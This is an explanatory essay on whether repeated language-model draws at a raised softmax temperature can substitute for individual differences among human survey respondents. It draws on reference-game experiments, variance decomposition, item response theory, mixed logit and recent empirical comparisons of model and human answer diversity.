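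McManus and colleagues argue that psychology studies minds, and each mind belongs to one person, so a theory about how people judge things should explain the judgements of individual people. Researchers who report only averages don't show how many participants had the effect. McManus and colleagues found published claims that described only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one. They also simulated sets of group effects that matched no participant.

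This happens to a small degree in the council's survey. The averages support the claim that residents prefer trees to car-free Sundays, and car-free Sundays to a parking charge, by 30 points in each case. But only A and C rank the proposals in that order. B scores the first two equally, and D scores the last two equally.

McManus and colleagues showed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers typical write-ups of results and asked what share of participants the word "people" referred to. Most respondents took it to mean a majority, and most thought a majority should show the effect for a claim about people to support a theory about individual minds.

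Counting how many people show an effect requires answers from the same person in both conditions. In 1999, Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large 9 is and another group to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9, presumably because each group had different numbers in mind for comparison. Nobody asked to compare the two numbers would say that 9 is larger. A language model without a persona presents the same difficulty, because its separate answers to two items do not belong to any one respondent.

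Knowing the whole distribution for each item does not solve this. Two residents gave the trees 90 and two gave them 70, while two gave car-free Sundays 70 and two gave them 30. Depending on who gave which answer, two, three or all four residents could prefer the trees. (Three do.)

### Reference games, player by player

In the reference game that Franke and colleagues used to test GPT-3.5, each participant answered only four items, too few to show whether some people consistently reasoned differently from others. An earlier experiment in *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) is much more informative because each participant completed 66 trials of a picture version of the game. Franke and Degen recruited 60 listeners and 60 speakers, excluded the 15 per cent with the most errors, and analysed the remaining 51 listeners and 50 speakers.

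The pictures showed robots, green monsters and purple monsters, each with a scarf, a red hat or a blue hat. Speakers could send only the messages "green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" and "blue hat". On a *simple* trial, the listener might see a robot with a red hat, a green monster with a red hat and a purple monster with a scarf, and receive the message "red hat". The robot is the target, because a speaker who meant the monster could have sent "green monster".

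A *complex* trial has the same structure as the interpretation items in the GPT-3.5 study. For example, the objects might be a green monster with a red hat, a green monster with a blue hat and a robot with a red hat, and the message might be "green monster". The target is the monster with the red hat, because "blue hat" would have singled out the other monster.

Franke and Degen distinguished three types of listener by what they assume about the speaker. The table shows how often each type would choose the target if it never made a mistake and had no other preference between objects.

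| Type of listener | Assumption about the speaker | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | None; picks any object the message fits | 50% | 50% |
| Exhaustive | Picks any true message at random | 100% | 50% |
| Gricean | Picks the most informative true message | 100% | 100% |

The last type is named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who described conversation as cooperative. It is the listener in the Rational Speech Act model.

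On average, listeners chose the target in 77 per cent of simple trials and 57 per cent of complex ones. Very different groups of people could produce those averages. Every listener could be a somewhat unreliable Gricean. With the Rational Speech Act model's parameter α set to 1, each would choose the target in 75 per cent of simple trials and 60 per cent of complex ones. Alternatively, the listeners could all be perfectly reliable, with 46 per cent literal, 40 per cent exhaustive and 14 per cent Gricean. That group would average exactly 77 and 57 per cent.

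Franke and Degen first fitted the all-Gricean theory to the averages, adding separate measurements of which objects stood out visually. Its predictions for speakers and listeners correlated at 0.997 with the observed frequencies. This is weak evidence for the theory because the correlation includes unambiguous trials, where nearly everybody chose the target, and distractors, which hardly anybody chose. Any sensible theory would predict both. According to *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Frank and Goodman's original evidence for the Rational Speech Act model has a similar weakness. The correlation was also high, but only about 17 per cent of the trials called for pragmatic reasoning.

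Franke and Degen then fitted each person's choices separately. In their second model, each participant has one of the three types throughout the experiment. From the data, they estimated that 30 per cent of listeners were literal, 56 per cent exhaustive and only 14 per cent Gricean. The model classified 48 of the 51 listeners with little ambiguity.

A model with three types can always fit at least as well as a model with one, so Franke and Degen compared them with a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the data. Each probability is averaged over the parameter values the model allowed beforehand, which penalises needless flexibility. The Bayes factor favoured the three-type model by more than 30 billion to one, even against a lenient version of the one-type theory in which 95 per cent of listeners were Gricean.

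Speakers were much more alike. An estimated 84 per cent were Gricean, in that they preferred the more informative message. The data favoured the lenient 95 per cent version over the mixed model by about four to one, but favoured the mixed model over a stricter version with 99 per cent Griceans by about 250 to one. The same near-perfect correlation had therefore covered one group in which most people fitted the theory and another in which most did not.

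The parameter α, which sets how reliably a player follows the preferred strategy, also changed. For listeners, the best value was 1.6 when Franke and Degen fitted the averages and 5.9 in the mixed model. The two fitting methods differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a higher value in the mixed model makes sense, because assuming that everyone is the same type makes disagreement between people look like randomness within each person.

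Letting α vary from person to person would not remove the need for separate listener types. An exhaustive listener is nearly perfect on simple trials but no better than chance on complex ones, and no value of α makes a Gricean listener behave this way. At α = 5, ignoring visual preferences, a Gricean listener would choose the target in 97 per cent of simple trials and 94 per cent of complex ones.

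*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* describes Franke and Degen's listeners as fairly consistent within each kind of trial, either choosing at chance or preferring the target at least three quarters of the time. But Franke and Degen assumed that each listener's type was fixed and did not test this. They defend the assumption by noting that listeners did not improve over the session, but this is true only of the average, and some people could have switched strategy in one direction while others switched in the other. No listener was tested in a second session, and whether a person's type carries over to other language tasks was an open question.

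The list of types may also be incomplete. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports a later experiment in which participants' explanations of their choices revealed that some were picking the odd one out. When told "red", they chose the only object that was not red, which none of the three types would do. The evidence for several kinds of listener is therefore stronger than the evidence for these particular three.

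### When the average is the right target

For many questions, the average is what matters. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* gives the example of whether a training programme improves reading on average. A school authority choosing between two programmes may need only that average. McManus and colleagues also accept designs that compare separate groups when the question is about differences between populations, and for many questions about interventions. For the weight of Galton's ox, the average guess was closer than almost any single guess.

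Group-level relationships can also be worth studying in their own right. According to Harvard Medical School, public-health researchers revisited Robinson's study and argued that where people live sometimes matters more than who they are. A state's school system, for instance, is a property of the state and can affect everyone in it.

An average is also a reasonable first guess about an individual when nothing else is known. Franke and Degen suggest that speakers may treat a stranger as typical of the population and adjust as they learn more. A language model given no description of a respondent is in a similar position, so it is fair to judge it on how well it predicts the population.

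Predicting an average is different from explaining it, however. In an example from Franke and Degen, half of a population seeks risk and the other half avoids it to the same extent. The average attitude is therefore neutral, and a theory of why people are neutral about risk would explain an attitude that nobody has. A model that predicted neutrality would still be useful to an insurer covering the whole population, but not to one setting terms for a single customer.

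Even the population forecast is accurate only if the mix of people stays the same. A new group of only exhaustive listeners would choose the target in nearly every simple trial. A model that correctly predicted 77 per cent for Franke and Degen's participants would be more than 20 points too low for this group.

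## Can softmax temperature stand in for differences between people?

A researcher who needs a varied sample could draw many answers from a language model without giving it a persona, treat each answer as coming from a different person, and raise the softmax temperature until the answers vary about as much as people's do. Franke and colleagues doubt that separate draws are analogous to different people, because a person often uses language in a consistently literal or more sophisticated way across questions.

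### The case for the analogy

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many people with different opinions wrote the text that a model learned from.
2. A model that predicts this text well gives each answer a probability equal to the share of people who would give it.
3. Drawing an answer from the model is therefore like picking a person at random and asking them.
4. If the model's distribution is too narrow or too wide, a change of temperature can correct it.

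The idea that models learn a mixture of authors is a respectable one. *SoK* (2023), a review of what language models memorise, writes the probability of a text y as

p(y) = Σ w × p(y | author's style)

where the sum runs over the authors in the training data and w is how common each style is in the model's output.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network on them without labelling who wrote which. The articles the network produced matched the mix of authors closely, with 31 per cent consistent with the first type, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent with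 only the third.

Suppose a model did equally well on a yes-or-no version of the council's question about car-free Sundays, so that if 70 per cent of a large town would say yes, the model says yes with probability 0.7. A hundred draws from the model and a hundred randomly chosen residents would each give about 70 yeses, and no statistical test could distinguish the model's list from the town's. The draws would predict the result of that one question as well as the residents' answers would.

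Actual models are further from this ideal. The people who write online are not a random sample of any town, and later training changes the distribution. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models tuned on human feedback put nearly all the probability on a single next token, more so than models trained only to predict text. Those models are older, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites similar findings from more recent work. Models' probabilities were fairly accurate after the initial training on text and became less accurate with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

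Adjusting the softmax temperature is a standard way to correct this kind of overconfidence. But even if it gave the model exactly the right distribution for every item, a draw from the model would still not be equivalent to a person.

### One spread, several populations

The variation in answers to a single item has two sources, which the *law of total variance* separates:

total variance = average variance within persons + variance between persons' means

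Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | person)] + Var(E[Y | person])

The within-person part measures how much someone's answers would vary if they answered the same item repeatedly. The between-person part measures how much people's long-run averages differ. In the response model, occasion noise makes up the within-person part, and the person effect and person-by-item effect make up the between-person part.

Comparing three towns, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0, shows why the total is not enough. In the undecided town, every resident has a 0.7 probability of saying yes each time. In the divided town, 70 per cent of residents always say yes and 30 per cent always say no. The third town is in between, with half the residents saying yes 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time.

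| Town | Yes answers | Variance within persons | Variance between persons | Total variance | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 58% |
| In between | 70% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Divided | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 100% |

An undecided resident asked twice says yes both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and no both times with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the two answers agree 58 per cent of the time. For any yes-or-no item, the rate of agreement is 1 minus twice the within-person variance, provided a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. For example, if residents repeated their answers 90 per cent of the time, the within-person variance would be 0.05, leaving 0.16 of the total variance of 0.21 between people.

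A survey that asks each resident once finds that 70 per cent say yes in each of the three towns, and a larger sample would only measure that share more precisely. But the differences between the towns matter to the council. If it invited everyone who said yes to help organise the car-free Sundays, about 30 per cent of those invited in the undecided town would say no at the first meeting, while nobody in the divided town would.

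Repeated calls to a language model behave like the undecided town. The same model with the same prompt has a 0.7 probability of answering yes every time, so two draws agree 58 per cent of the time and all the variance is within-person. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) draw the same distinction in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a study that uses models in place of human participants to evaluate explanations of AI decisions. They point out that repeated sampling at a given temperature does not establish that a model has reproduced the differences between people. Their study does not need to reproduce those differences, because it only ranks types of explanation by their average results, and an error that is the same for every type does not change the ranking.

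Answers to other items also help tell the towns apart. Suppose the council asks about closing the street on Saturdays too, and again 70 per cent say yes. If the same residents of the divided town support both closures, 70 per cent say yes twice, compared with only 49 per cent in the undecided town. The covariance between the two answers is 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21 in the divided town and zero in the undecided town.

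A covariance of zero can occur with or without stable differences between people. If 70 per cent of people firmly support car-free Sundays and 70 per cent firmly support a new swimming pool, but the two opinions are unrelated, 49 per cent will support both. The result would be the same if everyone were undecided and had an independent 70 per cent chance of supporting each proposal. Covariance across items can reveal stable differences, but the council would have to repeat the questions to show that there are none.

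### Holland's two readings of a test score

Psychometricians discussed this ambiguity long before language models existed, because their formulas contain it. Item response theory, which He-Yueya and colleagues used to compare item difficulties, gives the probability that a person of a given ability answers an item correctly. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Georg Rasch assigned that probability to the individual.

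Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, called this the "stochastic subject" interpretation and contrasted it with one based on random sampling. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain the difference with an imaginary test-taker called John, whose level of intelligence gives him a 70 per cent chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. On the stochastic subject reading, John himself would sometimes get it right and sometimes wrong, as in the undecided town. On the sampling reading, which matches the divided town, 70 per cent of people at John's level would always get it right and the other 30 per cent would always get it wrong, so chance only affects who takes the test.

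Researchers can often use test models without deciding which reading is correct, because both predict the same share of right answers. To move from one reading to the other, they have to assume that the model has the same form within each person as it has between people. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption, called *local homogeneity*, does not follow from the rest of the model. Borsboom and colleagues add that nobody can test it, because a person would have to answer the same item many times independently, with their memory of it wiped in between.

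The memory problem also limits what the council can learn by asking again. Residents who remember last month's answer may repeat it to appear consistent, which would make an undecided town look divided. A longer gap reduces this risk but gives people more time to change their minds. Repeated answers are still the most direct evidence available of within-person variance, though they don't measure it exactly.

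A researcher can't ask John the same question a thousand times and get independent answers, but can do this with a language model, because a fresh call normally has no access to earlier ones. The stochastic subject reading is therefore literally true of a model called with a fixed prompt. How far it is true of people is an empirical question. Counting the thousand answers as a thousand people assumes that repeated answers from one stochastic subject vary in the same way as answers from a population.

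### What temperature does to the probabilities

Temperature divides the difference between any two scores by T. The log-odds between options j and k are therefore

log(Pⱼ / Pₖ) = (Sⱼ − Sₖ) / T

An equivalent method, which Mattei and Loureiro point out needs only the probabilities, is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. Take three options with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At T = 2 the power is ½, so the calculation uses square roots:

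- The square roots are 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.275.
- Dividing each by 1.275 gives 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08.

The leading option has lost nearly a fifth of its share to the other two.

For a single choice among fixed options, Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature always increases *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, unless the spread is already even. They also show that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by adjusting the temperature is the closest to the original in a precise mathematical sense. Temperature is also the only adjustment linear in the scores that never changes which option is most likely.

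These properties make temperature well suited to correcting confidence, for example when a forecaster ranks the possible outcomes correctly but is too sure of the favourite. The statistician David Cox used the same adjustment in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough.

Matching the disagreement between people often requires a different ranking of the options. Suppose that 60 per cent of people choose the first of the three options above, 5 per cent the second and 35 per cent the third, because a large minority sees the matter differently. At a temperature of about 3.4, the model also gives the first option 60 per cent, but it gives the second 24 per cent and the third 16. No temperature would put the third ahead of the second. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) notes that temperature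 can only add randomness to the distribution a model already has.

On the council's scale from 0 to 100, two of the four residents answered 70 on car-free Sundays and two answered 30. Suppose a model can choose only between 30, 50 and 70, and gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its mean of 50 matches the residents' mean, but its variance is 80 and theirs is 400. Raising the temperature moves the three probabilities towards one third each, where the variance would be about 267. So even an infinite temperature gives too little variance, and at every finite temperature the model's most common answer is 50, which no resident gave.

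If the model's distribution had peaks at 30 and 70, changing the temperature would have kept both, but it cannot turn a single peak into two.

The problem is harder to see when an item has only two options, because some temperature will match the human split exactly as long as the model and the majority favour the same option. But the temperature that fits one item may not fit the next, and setting a separate temperature for each item requires human answers to that item, so the temperatures would record how much people disagree rather than predict it.

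These results apply to a single choice, such as a one-token answer or the option scores that Franke and colleagues used. When a model writes a longer answer, the software applies the temperature to each token, which can change how the complete answers rank by probability. Suppose an answer starts with "neutral" 40 per cent of the time and "strongly" 60 per cent of the time, and "agree" and "disagree" follow "strongly" equally often. At T = 1 the complete answers have shares of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, so "neutral" is the most common. At T = 0.5 the shares are 31, 35 and 35 per cent (rounded), so "neutral" is the least common. Mattei and Loureiro therefore warn that a higher temperature may not make generated text more diverse. The effect of temperature is less predictable for longer answers, but it still changes only the probabilities of the next token and contains no information about who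 is answering.

### Separate calls do not add up to respondents

Suppose a council asks 20 yes-or-no questions, 70 per cent of the town says yes to each, and a model says yes to each with the correct probability of 0.7. If a researcher fills each row of a table with answers from 20 separate model calls, one per question, each column has the right share of yeses.

The rows are wrong if the town is divided into people who support everything and people who oppose everything. Real residents then give either 20 yeses or none, and their totals have an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 9.2. The totals in the model's table have the same average but a standard deviation of only 2.0. More than 95 per cent of its rows have between 10 and 18 yeses, and a row with none would almost never occur.

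Raising the temperature does little to reproduce differences between people. The variance of a yes-or-no answer cannot exceed 0.25, so the variance of a total of 20 independent answers cannot exceed 5, a standard deviation of 2.2. Reaching even that would require a 50–50 split on every question, which would erase the differences between questions. The missing variance in the totals comes from the covariance between answers to different questions, which is zero for independent calls at any temperature.

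Most psychological questionnaires depend on this covariance. A personality scale asks several related questions because people who agree with one tend to agree with the others, and researchers infer traits from that pattern. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a questionnaire designed to measure five traits, on which a model's answers form three or seven groups instead. Lin also cites evidence that models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

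Several things could cause such contradictions, including a general tendency to agree, but drawing each answer independently would produce them even if the model's probabilities matched the population's exactly. If half of a population agrees only with the first statement and half only with the second, no person agrees with both. If the two answers are drawn independently, about a quarter of the simulated respondents would agree with both statements and another quarter with neither.

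A persona prompt gives the calls in the same row something in common, but it does not change what the temperature contributes. With the persona held constant, repeated runs differ only through the model's randomness. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), that randomness amounted to about 12 per cent of the human variance that the personas left unexplained.

### What if each respondent had a different temperature?

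A researcher could use one temperature for all the calls in a row and a different one for the next row. Some simulated respondents would then answer more consistently than others, which would be a real difference between them. Economists who study how people choose between products or routes have examined this kind of variation in detail with a model called *mixed logit*.

In mixed logit, each person gives every option a score that depends on its features and on how much that person cares about each feature. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The weights β that people attach to the features vary over the population with a distribution f(β). For one person who makes a series of choices, the probability of the whole series is

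P(series) = ∫ [P(choice 1 | β) × P(choice 2 | β) × …] f(β) dβ

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the choices for each set of weights, then averages the products over people. In the divided town, the probability of two yeses is 0.7 × (1 × 1) + 0.3 × (0 × 0) = 0.7. With separate calls to a language model, each probability is already an average over people, so multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

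The softmax function itself is not the problem. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) proves that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any model in which people choose the option with the greatest utility, to any desired accuracy. Mixed logit is this flexible because it lets the weights differ between people.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, distinguish two ways in which the weights can differ. *Scale* differences multiply all of a person's weights by the same positive number, while *taste* differences change how much one feature matters relative to another. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, write scale as a factor α that multiplies the scores, as 1/T does in the language-model formula. Giving each simulated respondent a personal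 temperature therefore introduces only scale differences.

Suppose residents choose between a street plan with more trees and one with more parking, and everybody scores the first at 2 and the second at 1. A resident chooses the trees 73 per cent of the time at T = 1, 95 per cent at T = ⅓ and 52 per cent at T = 10. Nobody prefers the parking, whatever their temperature. A resident with the opposite scores would choose the parking 73 per cent of the time at T = 1.

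The same limit applies to the question on car-free Sundays. If the model favours yes, each simulated respondent's probability of saying yes lies between 50 and 100 per cent, whatever the temperature. With the average held at 70 per cent, the respondents differ most when 40 per cent of them always say yes and 60 per cent answer at random. The variance between them is then 0.06, less than a third of the 0.21 in the divided town. If asked twice, they would give the same answer 70 per cent of the time on average, and none would be a firm opponent.

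Hess and Rose argue that choice data alone cannot separate scale from taste. Only the product of the two affects the choices, so many published claims to have measured scale differences are mistaken. Hess and Train illustrate this with people choosing household appliances. Suppose the weights buyers give to rebates and cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may respond strongly to every feature, some may like both offers, and others may want the rebate because they dislike borrowing. The correlation combines all these influences, and the choices don't show how much each contributes.

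Temperature can't account for all the differences between people, even though scale and taste are hard to tell apart. If people differed only in scale, all their weights would rise and fall in exact proportion, and many real data sets rule that out. For example, a single multiplier could not explain the differences among Alpine hikers in a study that Hess and Train mention. Hikers who valued warming huts tended to prefer easier trails, while those who preferred difficult trails tended to like rope assists.

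Even a person who looks erratic may be choosing consistently. In mixed logit, small weights mean that the features in the model explain little of the person's behaviour, and the rest may come from features that the researcher left out. If a data set did not record bus stops, a resident who chooses street plans by their distance from one would seem to choose at random, but would make the same choices next time. Raising the temperature to imitate this resident would replace a stable preference with noise.

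### When answers share a context

Answers can covary when a model gives them all in one exchange, because each depends on the ones before it. Andreas's encyclopedia shows how strong this dependence can be. Two articles from the network could contradict each other, but the network could predict the statements within an article well only if they fit a single author. After five statements, Andreas could use the network's internal state to identify the type of author the article implied, with 98 per cent accuracy.

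A model that had learned the divided town's opinions equally well would say yes to the first question with probability 0.7. If it said yes, it would almost always say yes to the second, and if it said no, it would keep saying no for the rest of that row. Over many contexts, the rows would have nearly the right covariance. This is the best version of the idea that a model contains a population, but the covariance comes from the context shared by the answers in a row, not from temperature.

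A high temperature would weaken the effect. Suppose that after each yes the model gives another yes a probability of 0.98. At T = 1, a row that starts with yes has a 68 per cent chance of containing 20 yeses. At T = 2, the probability of another yes falls to 0.875, and the chance of 20 yeses falls to 8 per cent. A researcher who raised the temperature to get more varied respondents would make each respondent less consistent, and the rows would look more like those from the undecided town.

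Andreas acknowledges that real models infer an author much less cleanly than this small network did. A shared context can also introduce distortions, such as effects of question order, and it affects the sample size. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares a model that answers 40 prompts in one session to a participant who reads 40 sentences. The 40 answers are clustered within the session, and analysing them as if they came from 40 independent participants is an error known as pseudoreplication.

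## What happens in experiments when the temperature is raised?

Most experiments on temperature measure how much a model's answers to an item vary. This variation doesn't show whether individuals are each undecided or hold firm but different views. Telling these apart requires at least two answers from each individual. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) collected two answers from each simulated person and compared them with pairs of answers from real people.

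### Two colours for each word

The human answers came from an experiment that Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins published in 2022. Participants saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and clicked on the one of 88 colours that they most associated with it. Each person went through the words twice, giving two colours per word. Murthy and colleagues gave the same 199 words to language models, which answered with six-digit colour codes. The researchers simulated 150 subjects, each with two answers per word.

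*Internal variability* is the distance between one subject's first and second colour for a word, and *population variability* is the average distance between the colours that different subjects chose. Both are measured in a colour space where distance approximates how different two colours look to people. If everybody drew from the same distribution of colours, the two would be equal on average. In the human data, internal variability was lower than population variability, as expected if people have stable associations of their own.

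To put a number on this, Murthy and colleagues calculated, for each word,

d = average over subjects of |internal variability − population variability| / √2

and then averaged d over the words. People scored 15.82. No model reached that value at any temperature or with any prompt.

The researchers ran each model at its default temperature (between 0.7 and 1.0), at 1.5 and at 2.0. In separate runs at the default temperature, they varied the text before the question, which was either a persona (with a random race, gender, home town, age and occupation), an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, such a sentence with its words shuffled, or nothing. Both methods raised d, but the regression coefficient was about three times as large for prompts (0.294) as for temperature (0.093). The larger effect of prompts was not due to the personas, since unrelated and shuffled sentences increased diversity more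 than personas did.

Even the small effect of temperature is weak evidence that the simulated subjects had become different from one another. The formula uses the absolute difference between each subject's internal variability and the population variability, so random noise can also increase d. Suppose every subject picks red or blue at random each time, and the two colours are 100 units apart. The population variability is 50, and each subject's internal variability is either 0 or 100. Both values are 50 away from the population variability, so d is about 35. If instead half the subjects always pick red and the other half always pick blue, internal variability is 0 for everyone, population variability is still 50, and d is again about 35.

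Comparing the average internal variability with the population variability avoids this problem, and Murthy and colleagues plotted that comparison too. For people, internal variability was generally lower than population variability. For the models, they were nearly equal in every setting. This was almost inevitable when temperature was the only source of variation, because separate draws from one prompt all come from the same distribution.

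### Disagreement without different concepts

The second task asked questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" The words were common animals and American politicians, and the human answers came from a 2023 study by Martí and colleagues. A clustering method groups respondents by their patterns of judgement and estimates the probability that a population has more than one concept of a given word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

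Most models scored far below the human level, although a few without preference training reached it. They also did not show more diversity for politicians than for animals. Prompts and temperature had tiny effects, with coefficients of 0.019 and −0.018 respectively. A higher temperature was associated with slightly *fewer* signs of multiple concepts.

Two people picked at random gave the same judgement about half the time, and two simulated subjects agreed equally often or less. But the simulated subjects did not fall into groups that understood "finch" or a politician's name in different ways. A higher temperature can produce any amount of disagreement without creating such groups.

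Murthy and colleagues also tested the effect of *preference training*, in which developers train a model towards answers that people or another AI system have judged to be better. They compared five pairs of models, with one model in each pair having had this training and the other not. Preference training lowered diversity in both tasks, with coefficients of −0.495 for colours and −0.079 for concepts. The main exception was the pair based on Google's Gemma in the colour task, when the temperature was varied.

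The evidence is more about training on AI preferences than on human ones. Only one of the five preference-trained models, Llama 2 chat, had learned from human feedback, and the model paired with it gave so many invalid answers that the researchers dropped it from both tasks. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the point about separate draws from one prompt applies to a model of any size.

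### How much wider do the answers get?

Newer models differ widely in how much their answers vary at a temperature of 1. *CogGym* (2026), a large comparison of human and machine cognition, measured the variability of repeated answers to each item. GPT-5.2 showed 72 per cent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 per cent, Gemma 4 14 per cent and Claude Opus 10 per cent. Even models that tracked the human averages reasonably well varied less than people did. For its main results, *CogGym* instead asked models to predict the distribution of human answers directly.

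Whether a higher temperature can close such a gap depends on how much probability the model gives to answers other than its most likely one. Brousse and Radpour studied a case where the model gave those other answers almost no probability. They showed 108 people 60 sentences about someone's ability to do something, such as bake a cake, half with the word "even" and half with "only". "Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is a poor baker, while "only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that he is a good one. Participants rated the person's ability from 1 to 5, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave 20 ratings for each combination of sentence and scale layout.

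People's ratings averaged 2.07 for "even" and 4.31 for "only". Llama's averaged 1.41 and 5.00, so it reproduced the contrast but exaggerated it. An average of 5.00 means that Llama gave every "only" sentence the top rating in every run. Brousse and Radpour then tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on some of the sentences, and the answers hardly changed. They give no figures, but the result is unsurprising. If a model gives the rating 4 a probability of one in a million at a temperature of 1, and the rating 5 all the rest, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of a 4 to one in a thousand. Twenty runs would still almost always produce twenty 5s. Raising the probability of a 4 to 10 per cent would take a temperature above 6.

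Open-ended questions allow more varied answers. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, used a word-association task, in which people see a cue word and say what comes to mind. The human data had answers from about 100 people for each of 490 cues. The researchers ran three models 100 times per cue at temperatures of 0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2, and counted the distinct first answers.

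They also measured how *typical* the answers were. An answer's score is how many standard deviations more popular it is among people than the average human answer to the same cue. The typicality in the table is the mean score over all of a model's answers, including repeats.

| | Distinct answers per cue, T = 1 | Distinct answers per cue, T = 2 | Typicality, T = 1 | Typicality, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
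| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| People | 38.4 | | 1.67 | |

For example, people gave 30 different answers to the cue "beach", and 47 per cent of people said "sand". At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave 17 different answers and said "sand" 49 per cent of the time, close to the human rate. Qwen said "sand" in all 100 runs. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person who always gives the most common answer, and even a temperature of 2 barely changed its answers.

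A higher temperature would probably have pushed the number of distinct answers from Mistral and Llama past the human figure, but the extra answers were already mostly unlike those people give. At a temperature of 2, Mistral's typical distinct answer was one that people rarely or never give. Llama matched human typicality between temperatures of 1 and 1.5, where it gave 7 to 17 distinct answers per cue, less than half as many as people. None of the three models matched people on both the number and the typicality of distinct answers at any tested temperature.

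Another way to get more variety is to change the model. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations without varying the temperature. The configurations differed in whether and how long the model reasoned before answering. The task was to name as many words beginning with F as possible in a minute. Each of 106 people had a simulated counterpart, whose prompt stated that person's age, education and number of correct words.

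Together, the people produced 476 different words. The most varied configuration, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226 in about the same number of answers. Newer models were often less varied, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet producing 110 different words and Gemini 3 Pro 73. Reasoning reduced variety in the Claude models, but GPT-5.2 became slightly more varied, going from 139 words at low reasoning effort to 158 at high effort.

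Qiu and colleagues then built mixed groups by picking a model at random for each simulated person. Across 1,000 such groups, the average was 179 different words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced alone. The models mostly used the same words. For an average pair, 74 per cent of the words in the smaller vocabulary also appeared in the larger one. Sampling from many models at their usual settings therefore missed most of the unusual human answers.

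### Closer matches to human distributions

The strongest evidence for raising the temperature comes from simulations of business decisions. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, 2025) had models repeat nine laboratory experiments on topics such as ordering stock, setting auction prices and forecasting demand. The models often reproduced the direction of the human effects, but their answers were too concentrated. In one experiment, participants decide how many units to stock before they know the demand. People's orders covered a wide range, but orders from four strong models were concentrated on a few numbers.

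Zhang and colleagues measured the mismatch with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For Llama 3.3, the difference in spread, which a higher temperature ought to reduce, accounted for more than 70 per cent of the mismatch in four of the nine experiments.

One study tested nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0 on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, combined with various rules for discarding unlikely tokens. Compared with the default settings, the best combination reduced the distance from the human answers by 12 to 76 per cent, depending on the experiment. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the reduction was 4 to 51 per cent. In most of the experiments, the tuned 32-billion-parameter model came as close to the human answers as GPT-4 or a Qwen model more than twice its size did with default settings.

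The table shows the distance for five decisions by the 32-billion-parameter model, using the best discarding rule at each temperature. The decisions are measured in different units, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Decision | T = 0.5 | T = 1.5 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum auction price, one bidder | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Minimum auction price, ten bidders | 23.6 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 16.0 |
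| Stock order, high-profit product | 44.9 | 45.5 | 32.0 | 37.9 |
| Orders in a supply chain with shared stock data | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 134.7 |
| Supplier's production capacity | 31.9 | 36.4 | 49.7 | 55.6 |

The auction prices kept improving up to the highest temperature. The stock orders were best at a temperature of 3, the supply-chain orders became far worse at 4, and the capacity decisions were best at the lowest temperature. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single setting is likely to work for all experiments. They found the best settings by comparing the output with human answers, so a researcher without human data would not know which temperature to choose.

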